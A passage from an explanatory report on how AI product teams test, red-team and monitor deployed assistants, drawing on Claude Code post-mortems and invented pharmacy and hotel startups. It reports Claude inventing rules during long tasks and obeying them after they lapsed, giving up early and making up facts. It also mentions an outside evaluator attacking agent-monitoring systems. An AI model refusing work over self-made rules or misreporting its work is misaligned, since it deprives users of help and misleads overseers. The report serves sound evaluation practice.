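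Line-by-line testing, which researchers call ablation, shows what each instruction in a prompt contributes. The pharmacy company might have 15 instructions and 40 test questions. It would run every question five times with the complete prompt, then five times with each instruction missing, for a total of 3,200 replies. At one cent a reply this would cost $32, so it is affordable once a month or after a major rewrite. There are three problems to watch for:

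- If two lines do the same thing, removing either one may change nothing. With both "be brief" and "keep replies under 60 words" in the prompt, the assistant might still leave out the pharmacist advice when only one of them is missing. The team should also remove related lines together.
- At the usual 5% significance level, there is a 54% chance that at least one of 15 harmless lines will look guilty, if the comparisons are independent. The team should test any suspect line again before deleting it.
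- A safety instruction can lower a helpfulness score. A line that stops the assistant from giving doses for newborns might look harmful in a quality suite, so the team has to include dangerous questions before it uses the results to shorten the prompt.

Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. In a soak period, a team leaves a change running for a set time before releasing it more widely, to expose faults that appear only with prolonged use. In a gradual rollout, it gives the change to a growing share of customers, as Fin does. Neither is enough alone, since the length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing and Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025.

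These remedies are easy for a small company to adopt, but they detect less there. If the pharmacy company gives a new version to 5% of its customers for a week, it will have about 62 conversations to read. A fault that spoils one conversation in 20 has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that spoils one in 100 has a 46% chance. The main benefit of the limited release is that fewer customers encounter a fault. If a new version could change a dose, the company should still start by giving it to no customers.

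Gradual rollouts can also make complaints harder to interpret, because customers use different versions at the same time. Both reviews describe complaints that seemed inconsistent for this reason. The startup should therefore start recording the prompt version, model and settings with every conversation before it releases changes in stages.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When engineers gave the review tool the faulty caching code and all the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A startup can try this easily, since all its code may be in one place. However, catching one bug afterwards doesn't show how many others the tool would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

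### User reports as a detector

Anthropic began investigating reports of the 2026 problems in early March, but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation, as it had in 2025. It credits its users with making it possible to identify and fix the problems, especially users who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce.

For example, suppose the pharmacy company normally receives ten complaints a week from 1,250 conversations. A new fault affects 0.8% of conversations, or ten a week, and one in five of those customers complains. The total rises to about 12, but the company would receive 12 or more in about 30% of weeks without the fault. If the fault grew to affect 16% of conversations, there would be about 50 complaints, and the rise would be obvious. A team that watches only the total will therefore tend to notice a fault only after it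 has spread.

Sorting complaints by symptom can reveal it much sooner. If customers normally report a reply in the wrong alphabet once a year, two such reports would arrive in the same week by chance only about once in 5,500 weeks. A complaint that "the answers have got worse" is much harder to use, because people make it every week. The team can ask everyone who complains what they expected, what they got and when, then compare complaint rates before and after each change. A shared list of every release with its date and time would be enough to make this comparison.

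The most detailed report in 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun editing code before reading enough of it. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that violations flagged by a check for behaviour such as giving up early or avoiding responsibility rose from none in early March to about ten a day. Few customers will do this much work, but a startup could ask one or two of its heaviest users to keep a simple count of such problems.

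Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, under the name bcherny, while medium effort was still the default. He defended that setting and thought that a change in how the program displayed reasoning had probably distorted Laurenzo's analysis. When another user described the agent rushing to finish, he asked for a feedback number so the team could see whether the behavior was a fault or "within variance".

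A third user sent the numbers of five transcripts, which Cherny read. The user had used high effort throughout, so the lowered default could not explain the failures. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to think and suggested turning it off, but the user soon reported more poor results with it off. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't mention this feature, so the three causes it lists may not explain every complaint. Five transcripts from one person can't settle this, but they gave the team a more specific lead than thousands of posts saying that Claude had got worse.

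User reports can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the changes Anthropic later named. To separate habituation from a real decline, a team can rerun old conversations on the current version and have someone grade the old and new answers without knowing which is which.

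User reports are least useful when nobody is watching the model's output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that in an automated process, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later. Customers also don't report harm they can't see, so a week with few complaints is no reason to skip transcript reading or red-teaming.

A company's reaction to complaints also affects whether people keep reporting problems. Nolan writes that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, and that some customers felt "gaslit". She had reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, two days before the company shipped the length limits. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic issued an interim notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, eight days before the full review.

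In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre says developers most value information during an incident, including an acknowledgement, even before the cause is known, that someone is investigating. A startup can acknowledge a problem in one sentence: "Several customers say the assistant is forgetting their instructions, and we are looking into it."

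### Whether the remedies held

There seems to be no public audit of whether Anthropic carried out its 2026 commitments. Almost immediately, a Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the company said it had withdrawn them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed. But the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not the line Anthropic said it had removed, so the user and Anthropic could both be right.

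The best evidence of careful releases comes from August 2026, when Anthropic engineers made more than 3,000 changes to speed up the Claude website and desktop app. They released the riskiest changes to employees first, behind switches that let them turn a change off. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), the team says none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or had to be undone. The engineers also stopped using timings as a test because they varied too much. Instead, they counted processor instructions, which gave the same result every time. This is good evidence about changes to speed, but much weaker evidence about changes to what a model writes, where a fault can reach customers without anybody calling it an incident.

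Anthropic has also disclosed some faults quickly. On 19 June 2026, about 3% of Claude Code subscribers on two paid plans saw an incorrect usage limit, which blocked some from sending messages. The company announced and fixed the bug the same day, according to ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026). However, this fault was easy to detect because people who can't send messages complain at once.

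Anthropic's record on openness is mixed. In April, it said it would use a new account on X to explain product decisions in depth. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on some AI research requests, then withdrew the restrictions after two days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to ship, but called them "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026), the same words it had used about the lowered reasoning effort. No eval would have prevented this, because the restrictions were deliberate, but a rule that somebody must write the customer notice before a change ships might have.

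In November, Anthropic fixed faults that had charged customers for too much usage. The symptom resembles one from April, though the causes may be unrelated. Kiến Thức's *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí* reports that customers had already complained, including one who reached a weekly limit in about 30 hours. According to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026), Anthropic did not say how long the faults had lasted or how many accounts they affected, both of which a customer would expect in a post-mortem.

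Later that month, users accused Claude of sabotaging long research tasks. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this and attributed part of the behaviour to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Some complaints relied on Claude's own admissions, but the startup founder Drew Breunig, quoted in РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, said these prove nothing.

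Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also seen the excess caution in its own work, with both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Staff therefore met the same problem as customers, as the April remedies were partly meant to ensure, but Anthropic explained it publicly only after customers had complained. Arbus gave no date for a permanent fix. In the meantime, Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has set itself and drop any it no longer needs.

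## What the cases share, and a weekly schedule built from them

Anthropic's customers noticed the decline in Claude Code before the company could confirm it, and Replit's chief executive learned about the deleted database from a customer's post. Fin, by contrast, tests every change before most of its customers see it. The table below compares the main cases.

| Case | What starts a review | Who decides | What they can stop | How failures come to light | What record remains |
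|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurture Boss | The team chooses to read a batch of transcripts | The team, with a consultant's help | Not published | People read transcripts | Notes, and a count for each category of failure |
| Fin | Every change | Staff, under standing rules | Any release | Replayed conversations, LLM judges, live experiments | Old and new answers to the same conversations |
| Microsoft's AI red team | An operation on one product | The product team decides on repairs | Releases, through a separate board | Testers and automated attacks | The actor, methods, weakness and impact of each attack |
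| Tests that reached real companies | News of a similar incident at OpenAI | Anthropic | Evaluations and some training | A search of old transcripts | A public account that Anthropic later revised |
| Replit | A customer's complaint | The chief executive | The agent's access to live data | The customer | Public posts, but apparently no public post-mortem |
| GPT-4o | A planned release | People at OpenAI whose roles it has not published | The release | Testers, then users | A public post-mortem without owners or deadlines |
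| Claude Code | Customers' complaints | Anthropic | Each change, but only after release | Customers, then broader evals | A public post-mortem |

Fin and OpenAI both had a warning before a full release. Fin blocked the change because it already had a rule about hallucinations. OpenAI had no rule about testers' doubts, so its decision-makers weighed those doubts against good scores and launched. When a review began with a customer's complaint, as at Replit, the company could only limit harm that had started.

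### Why the routines differ

Some of the differences come from the stakes. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake". *R-BED* offers a way to apply this by classing a system as high-consequence if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, regardless of the safeguards the company adds. The invented pharmacy company therefore couldn't rate a double dose as minor on the grounds that a pharmacist should notice it. That seems right, since a busy pharmacist might miss it, and a lower rating would also mean less testing of the safeguard.

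The number of users affects how a company can find faults. A fault in one conversation in 1,000 would affect about 2,000 of Fin's conversations a week, enough to measure, but only about one a week at the pharmacy company. A small company needs people who read conversations and attack the product, because its statistics will rarely show a fault like this. But it can phone every affected customer, which would be much harder for Fin.

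Companies can also take more risks with changes they can reverse. However, rolling back the software doesn't undo what people have already done in response to its answers, as Cursor found with its support bot. A team can reasonably test a new greeting on live customers, but it should run tests before releasing anything that moves money, sends a parcel or changes a dose.

### A week at a company of twelve

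Suppose a twelve-person company sells a booking assistant to small hotels. The assistant answers guests' questions, changes bookings and gives refunds of up to €50. The company and its schedule are invented to show how the routines could fit together.

| Session | Who attends | Length | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: finding triage | The engineer on duty, the product manager and the support lead | 30 minutes | 5 minutes on last week's repairs. 20 on the severity, owner and due date of each new finding. 5 on anything that needs a post-mortem. |
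| Tuesday: transcript reading | The support lead, the product manager, the engineer who edits the prompt and the engineer who maintains the tests | 1 hour | 5 minutes on whether last week's fixes worked. 40 reading 20 transcripts. 10 grouping the failures. 5 assigning tests and repairs. |
| Wednesday: red-team session | Two people, in rotation | 2 hours | 10 minutes on the scope. 60 attacking. 30 reviewing the log. 20 writing up findings and storing the attacks that worked. |
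| Thursday: release review | The engineer responsible for the release, the engineer who maintains the tests, the support lead and the founder | 30 minutes | 5 minutes on what has changed. 10 on doubts, before anyone sees the scores. 10 on test results. 5 on the decision. |

The four sessions take 1.5, 4, 4 and 2 person-hours, a total of 11.5, or about 2.4% of the 480 hours that twelve people work in a 40-hour week. This excludes preparation and repairs. If each week produced three findings that took four hours each to fix, repairs would add 12 hours, bringing the total to 23.5 hours, or 4.9%.

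The order lets each session use the results of the one before. Monday's triage deals with the weekend's complaints, and Tuesday's reading may suggest a harm for Wednesday's testers to try. They test whatever the company plans to release on Thursday, so the company can watch the release on Friday while everyone is at work. Small edits can ship on any day if they pass the automated tests. The Thursday meeting covers new tools, new models, anything that failed a test, and the week's small edits taken together.

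Guides disagree about which transcripts to read. Agnost AI's *The Weekly Agent Review Meeting That Actually Improves the Product* advises against picking them at random, because one strange conversation can distract the team from recurring problems. It recommends reading groups such as abandoned conversations and those the assistant passed to a human. Agnost AI sells software that finds recurring patterns, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. tianpan.co suggests that three of the 20 should be random, and *AI Evals* recommends some random transcripts in every batch, since the other methods mostly find failures the team already knows how to look for. The hotel company could read ten random transcripts, plus five from complaints and five that involve a refund or a cancelled booking.

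Agnost AI is more convincing about what the meeting should produce, which is a specific change with an owner and a sign of success. "Pass the guest to a human when they dispute a charge" is a better result than "improve the prompt", which is poor because nobody can tell when it is finished. The sign of success could be fewer guests asking about the same charge twice, and the team checks for it at the start of the next meeting.

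One page is enough for the week's record. In Jam's *How Intercom Builds with AI, with CTO Darragh Curran*, Curran, a senior manager at the company behind Fin, recommends a weekly memo on changes in the main measures and the experiments that affected them. The hotel company also needs to record what it decided and what it didn't do:

| Entry | Week 14 |
|---|---|
| Changes | Shorter replies about late arrival. Proposed refund limit of €200. Same model version. |
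| Triage | Four new findings: one Important, three Low. One repair overdue by six days. |
| Transcripts | Read 20. Two of the ten random ones failed. New category: wrong check-out time. |
| Red team | Harm: a refund goes to the wrong guest. It happened in 1 of 35 attempts on the test copy. Rated Critical. Live refund tool off from 4 p.m. on Wednesday. |
| Release | Shorter replies shipped. Higher refund limit held until the tool passes a retest. |
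| Doubts | The support lead finds the shorter replies abrupt. Two examples attached. She will read ten more on Monday. |
| Exceptions | One. An engineer skipped the backtest for a spelling correction. Second this quarter. |
| Cancelled | Nothing |

### Post-mortems, overdue items and outsiders

Post-mortems should be held after specific events rather than on a fixed schedule. The hotel company could hold one after any confirmed Critical failure in the live product, any release it has to reverse, and any serious fault that a guest reports before the company's own checks find it. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, advise meeting soon after the incident, while people still remember what happened. They also describe Google's rule that every post-mortem of a user-visible failure must produce at least one high-priority action.

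Once a month, the founder and the product manager spend half an hour on overdue action items. PagerDuty's *Accountability*, for example, gives deadlines of 15 days for important actions after a highest-severity incident and 30 days after one at the next level. For each overdue item, the founder frees up time for it, sets one new date or closes it with a written reason. Lunney and colleagues recommend closing items that nobody will have time for, because these items distract people from the rest. For a Critical finding, though, the founder should close the item only if the feature stays off.

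Someone from outside the company attacks the product every quarter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses outside evaluators who work inside large AI developers with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A startup can't host someone for three weeks, but it can copy some of the terms the paper proposes. The two sides agree in advance on access, the evaluator decides what the report says, and a named senior employee has to respond to it.

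Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments as an option. The hotel company could let its outside tester choose any day in the quarter, so that staff can't prepare for the test. The tester would still need a test copy and a contact who knows the date.

### Four people, or a health product

The same 11.5 hours would take up 7.2% of a four-person company's working time. It could combine triage and the release review into one half-hour meeting for two people, have one pair read transcripts for 45 minutes, and hold a one-hour red-team session for two every other week. That averages 3.5 hours a week, or 2.2% of its working time. It should keep all its automated tests, because they take up no meeting time.

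In a team of four, independent review is harder to arrange than time, because the engineer who wrote a change may be the only one who understands it. A colleague can still repeat a failed conversation to check whether the problem is gone, without reading any code. For a Critical finding, the company could exchange an hour of review with another small startup.

The pharmacy company, which also has twelve people, needs more than the hotel company's schedule. Its pharmacist should attend the transcript reading and the release review, which adds 1.5 hours. About 25 of its 1,250 weekly conversations mention a child, and an LLM judge might flag 14 others. The pharmacist could read all 39 in about two hours, at three minutes each. This would bring the total to 15 hours, or 3.1% of the team's working hours.

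The pharmacist should also write the test questions about doses, or at least check them. *AI Evals* warns that test data written by a model often lacks subtle and unusual medical cases, and that checking this data is difficult. The guide also suggests making medical answers easier to verify, for example by having software show a doctor the facts it took from a patient's history, with links to the source, before it writes a report. The pharmacy assistant could show the leaflet and its date beside every dose, which might have exposed the old fever-syrup leaflet. The assistant would still need a regulator's approval where the law requires it.

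### Weekly meetings or checks on every change

A team that tests every change knows what it has just altered, so it can usually find the cause of a failure quickly. If a fault appears at a random time, the next weekly meeting is three and a half days away on average. At Fin's pace of 200 releases a day, a team that met weekly would have about 1,000 changes to discuss.

A trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Nobody at the pharmacy company edited anything when the manufacturer changed the syrup, and nobody at the hotel company would get an alert if a newspaper sent it a new kind of guest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes one large developer for testing its models when their abilities appear to have jumped. It argues for testing at frequent, fixed intervals instead, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large for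 the existing safeguards. A fixed meeting also lets a team consider together small changes that look harmless alone, as each of OpenAI's adjustments to GPT-4o did.

But reading transcripts weekly isn't as sensitive as its supporters sometimes claim. tianpan.co describes a new failure that affects 0.3% of conversations at first and 1.2% by the third week, and says that a team with broad sampling would spot it in the first week. A team that reads 20 random transcripts has about a 6% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 21% chance in the third.

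The choice also depends on the test. *AI Evals* suggests weighing what a test costs, whether it ever fails and how much damage it could prevent. Its examples include:

- a cheap program that checks whether an assistant saved a contact, which can run on every change even if it always passes
- an expensive judge of answer quality that always passes, which the team can retire or run every two weeks
- an expensive judge that checks whether a legal assistant has revealed confidential information, which should run before each release even if it always passes.

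*AI Evals* also advises teams to trigger a failure at least once before building a test for it. This avoids wasted work on quality problems, but it is too strict for severe harms. If two testers spend an afternoon trying to get the pharmacy assistant to recommend a dangerous dose and fail, a parent could still receive one.

*R-BED* combines its expiry dates with triggers. Each test result lists the components it depends on, so a change cancels only the results that relied on the changed part. If the hotel company replaces its refund tool, for example, it has to repeat the refund tests but not the ones about check-out times. The model affects everything in the product, so a new model cancels nearly all the results.

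Studies that compare one interval with another are hard to find. Husain and Shankar base their cycle of two to four weeks on teams they have seen, and *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) allows a mature product to move to monthly analysis if its usage stays the same. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with periodic visits and follow-up after incidents as a temporary substitute. They base this preference on the speed of AI progress, not on a comparison of intervals.

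A startup can collect some evidence of its own by recording, for every failure, when the fault began, when somebody found it and which session or test revealed it. After six months, the hotel company might learn that its red-team sessions reveal most of the serious faults and that it could hold triage every other week. That conclusion would rest on perhaps 20 or 30 failures, so the company should change one session at a time and be ready to change it back.

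### How the routines fail

Most of these problems are visible to anyone who looks at the weekly records:

| Failure | Observable sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed response to a bad score (the case-management company) | Nobody can say what would happen if the score halved | Write the response beside each test before running it |
| Doubts that can't stop a release (GPT-4o) | Testers object in conversation, but the record lists no doubts | Ask each tester for a written verdict before showing the scores |
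| A rising figure that hides harm (Fin) | Nobody has read the conversations behind the rise | Read ten conversations that the new version supposedly improved |
| Tests that don't match real use (Claude Code) | Customers report faults before any test fails | Count who found each fault first |
| A test system with an open connection (Anthropic and Irregular) | Nobody can produce the last isolation check | Attach the result to the record of each run |
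| A repair that misses older customers (Replit) | The item closed on the day the feature launched | Test one old account as well as a new one |
| Reviews cancelled in launch weeks | The weeks with the most changes have no record | Hold a 20-minute version and record what the team left out |
| Tests so easy that everything passes | No test has failed for two months | Plant a fault and see whether a test fails |
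| A pass rate that becomes a target | The rate rises while the number of tests falls | Compare only the tests that ran in both weeks |
| Action items that never close | Overdue items have no recent comment | Review them monthly by age |
| Knowledge held by one person | Sessions stop when that person is away | Have a colleague run the session once a month |
| Small exceptions that become normal | The same exception appears every few weeks | Count the exceptions to each rule |

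### Cancelled reviews and easy tests

Teams are most likely to cancel a review in a launch week, when there is most to review. Suppose the hotel company has a big launch in 12 weeks of the year and makes half its changes in those weeks. If it cancelled all four sessions in each of those weeks, it would save 138 hours and miss only 23% of its reviews, but half the year's changes would reach guests unreviewed.

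There is little direct evidence of how often AI startups do this. Ten of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had to argue for time and money for evaluation. One said that early in a project, user studies matter only as far as they help the project win support inside the company. Evaluation that has to be justified this way is easy to postpone. tianpan.co lists "We don't have time" among the usual excuses for skipping transcript reading. It claims that catching one fault a week earlier justifies a year of meetings twice over, but gives no figures. A better defence against skipping is a shorter meeting that people will hold. In a launch week, two people could read ten transcripts that involve the new feature and deal with any Critical findings.

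A test set becomes too easy when a team fixes the failures it covers and adds no new tests. The best evidence comes from public benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and chance could explain the differences between them. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap that chance would typically produce. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises their results, gives a rate of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so many recent benchmarks also no longer separated the leading models.

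Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Benchmarks that experts put together lasted longer, though differences in age may explain part of that. The study compares many models on public tests, so it can't show how quickly one startup's tests become too easy. It does suggest that a startup should expect this and ask its expert for harder questions.

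*AI Evals* says a 70% pass rate may be more useful than 100%, because the failures show what to improve. This makes sense for a quality suite, but a regression suite's high pass rate doesn't show whether the tests still work. To check, an engineer at the hotel company could delete the refund line from a test copy of the prompt and run the suite. If every test still passes, either the line has no effect or the suite doesn't test it.

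### Targets, unfinished actions and the indispensable person

Suppose the hotel company's founder promises investors a 95% pass rate. The suite has 200 cases and the assistant passes 176, or 88%. An engineer decides that 15 of the failed cases are unrealistic and deletes them. The assistant now passes 176 of 185, or 95%, although its answers to guests haven't changed. The engineer may be right about some of the 15, so this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. A colleague should approve each deletion, and the weekly record should give the number of cases as well as the rate.

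A second measure, like Fin's rule on hallucinations, also makes a target harder to game. Jam reports that Fin's resolution rate still rose from about 26% to over 50% with that rule in place, although these are the company's own figures. Separate pass rates help too, as with Descript's two suites. *AI Evals* suggests one rate for tests that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate.

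Google has the best evidence on unfinished action items, though it is from 2017. Lunney and colleagues drew on thousands of Google's post-mortems and named lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. On average, Google closed important actions faster than minor ones, but among actions still open, the important ones were almost as old as the minor ones. Priority apparently makes little difference to whether an item gets finished once it has been open for more than a few weeks, so the monthly check should sort items by age.

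*Why post-mortem action items die*, from a company that sells incident software, gives some likely reasons that actions go unfinished. People write them in a document that nobody reopens, word them as general aims ("improve alerting") or never ask about them when planning new work. If the hotel company adds three actions a week and finishes two, it will have 52 unfinished ones after a year. Finishing them can help years later. Google describes an outage that affected far less of its network than a similar one three years earlier, and credits the actions from the earlier post-mortem. Google chose this example, but few companies publish any account of a second, similar incident.

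A company can also depend too much on one person. If a single expert decides what counts as a failure, nobody else may know how to choose the transcripts, run the judge or tell a known false alarm from a new fault. Husain (2026) describes in *Case Study* how Lucas Machado Rocha turned his own evaluation work into tools that the whole team could run at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education charity with about a million monthly users. But Rocha wrote his grading criteria before looking at real failures, and most of the problems he listed never occurred, so the team labelled data it didn't need.

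Written instructions help, but people tend to leave out the steps they do without thinking. A colleague who tries to run the session alone will find the missing steps within an hour. At the hotel company, the support lead could skip one transcript reading a month and then compare the group's verdicts with her own. That would also show whether the others had learned her standard.

### When exceptions become normal

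The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle came back safely, and people gradually accepted damage that the design was supposed to prevent. Vaughan argued that this could happen without anyone deciding to be reckless, because each step was small and the previous one made it look reasonable.

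The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* gives everyday examples, such as skipping a step when time is short or putting off maintenance because the fault has "never caused a problem before". An engineer at the hotel company might skip the backtest for a spelling correction, then for a one-line edit, then for a new paragraph in the prompt, and someone who joined that month would learn that backtests are optional.

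Good results make this hard to notice. If each skipped test has a 5% chance of letting through a serious fault, the company could skip ten tests and still have about a 60% chance of seeing no harm. It would then seem to have ten pieces of evidence that the tests are unnecessary, even though ten skips without harm is the most likely outcome when the tests are needed.

None of the cases in the table clearly shows this process, perhaps because a post-mortem usually covers one decision and not the 20 similar ones before it. The hotel company would be more likely to notice it because its weekly page lists every exception. After the third exception to the same rule in a quarter, the founder should either enforce the rule or change it for everyone. Changing it may be right, since a full backtest for a spelling correction is probably a waste of time. But the company should decide this in an ordinary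 week, with someone present who didn't write the edits, and specify which edits the new rule covers.
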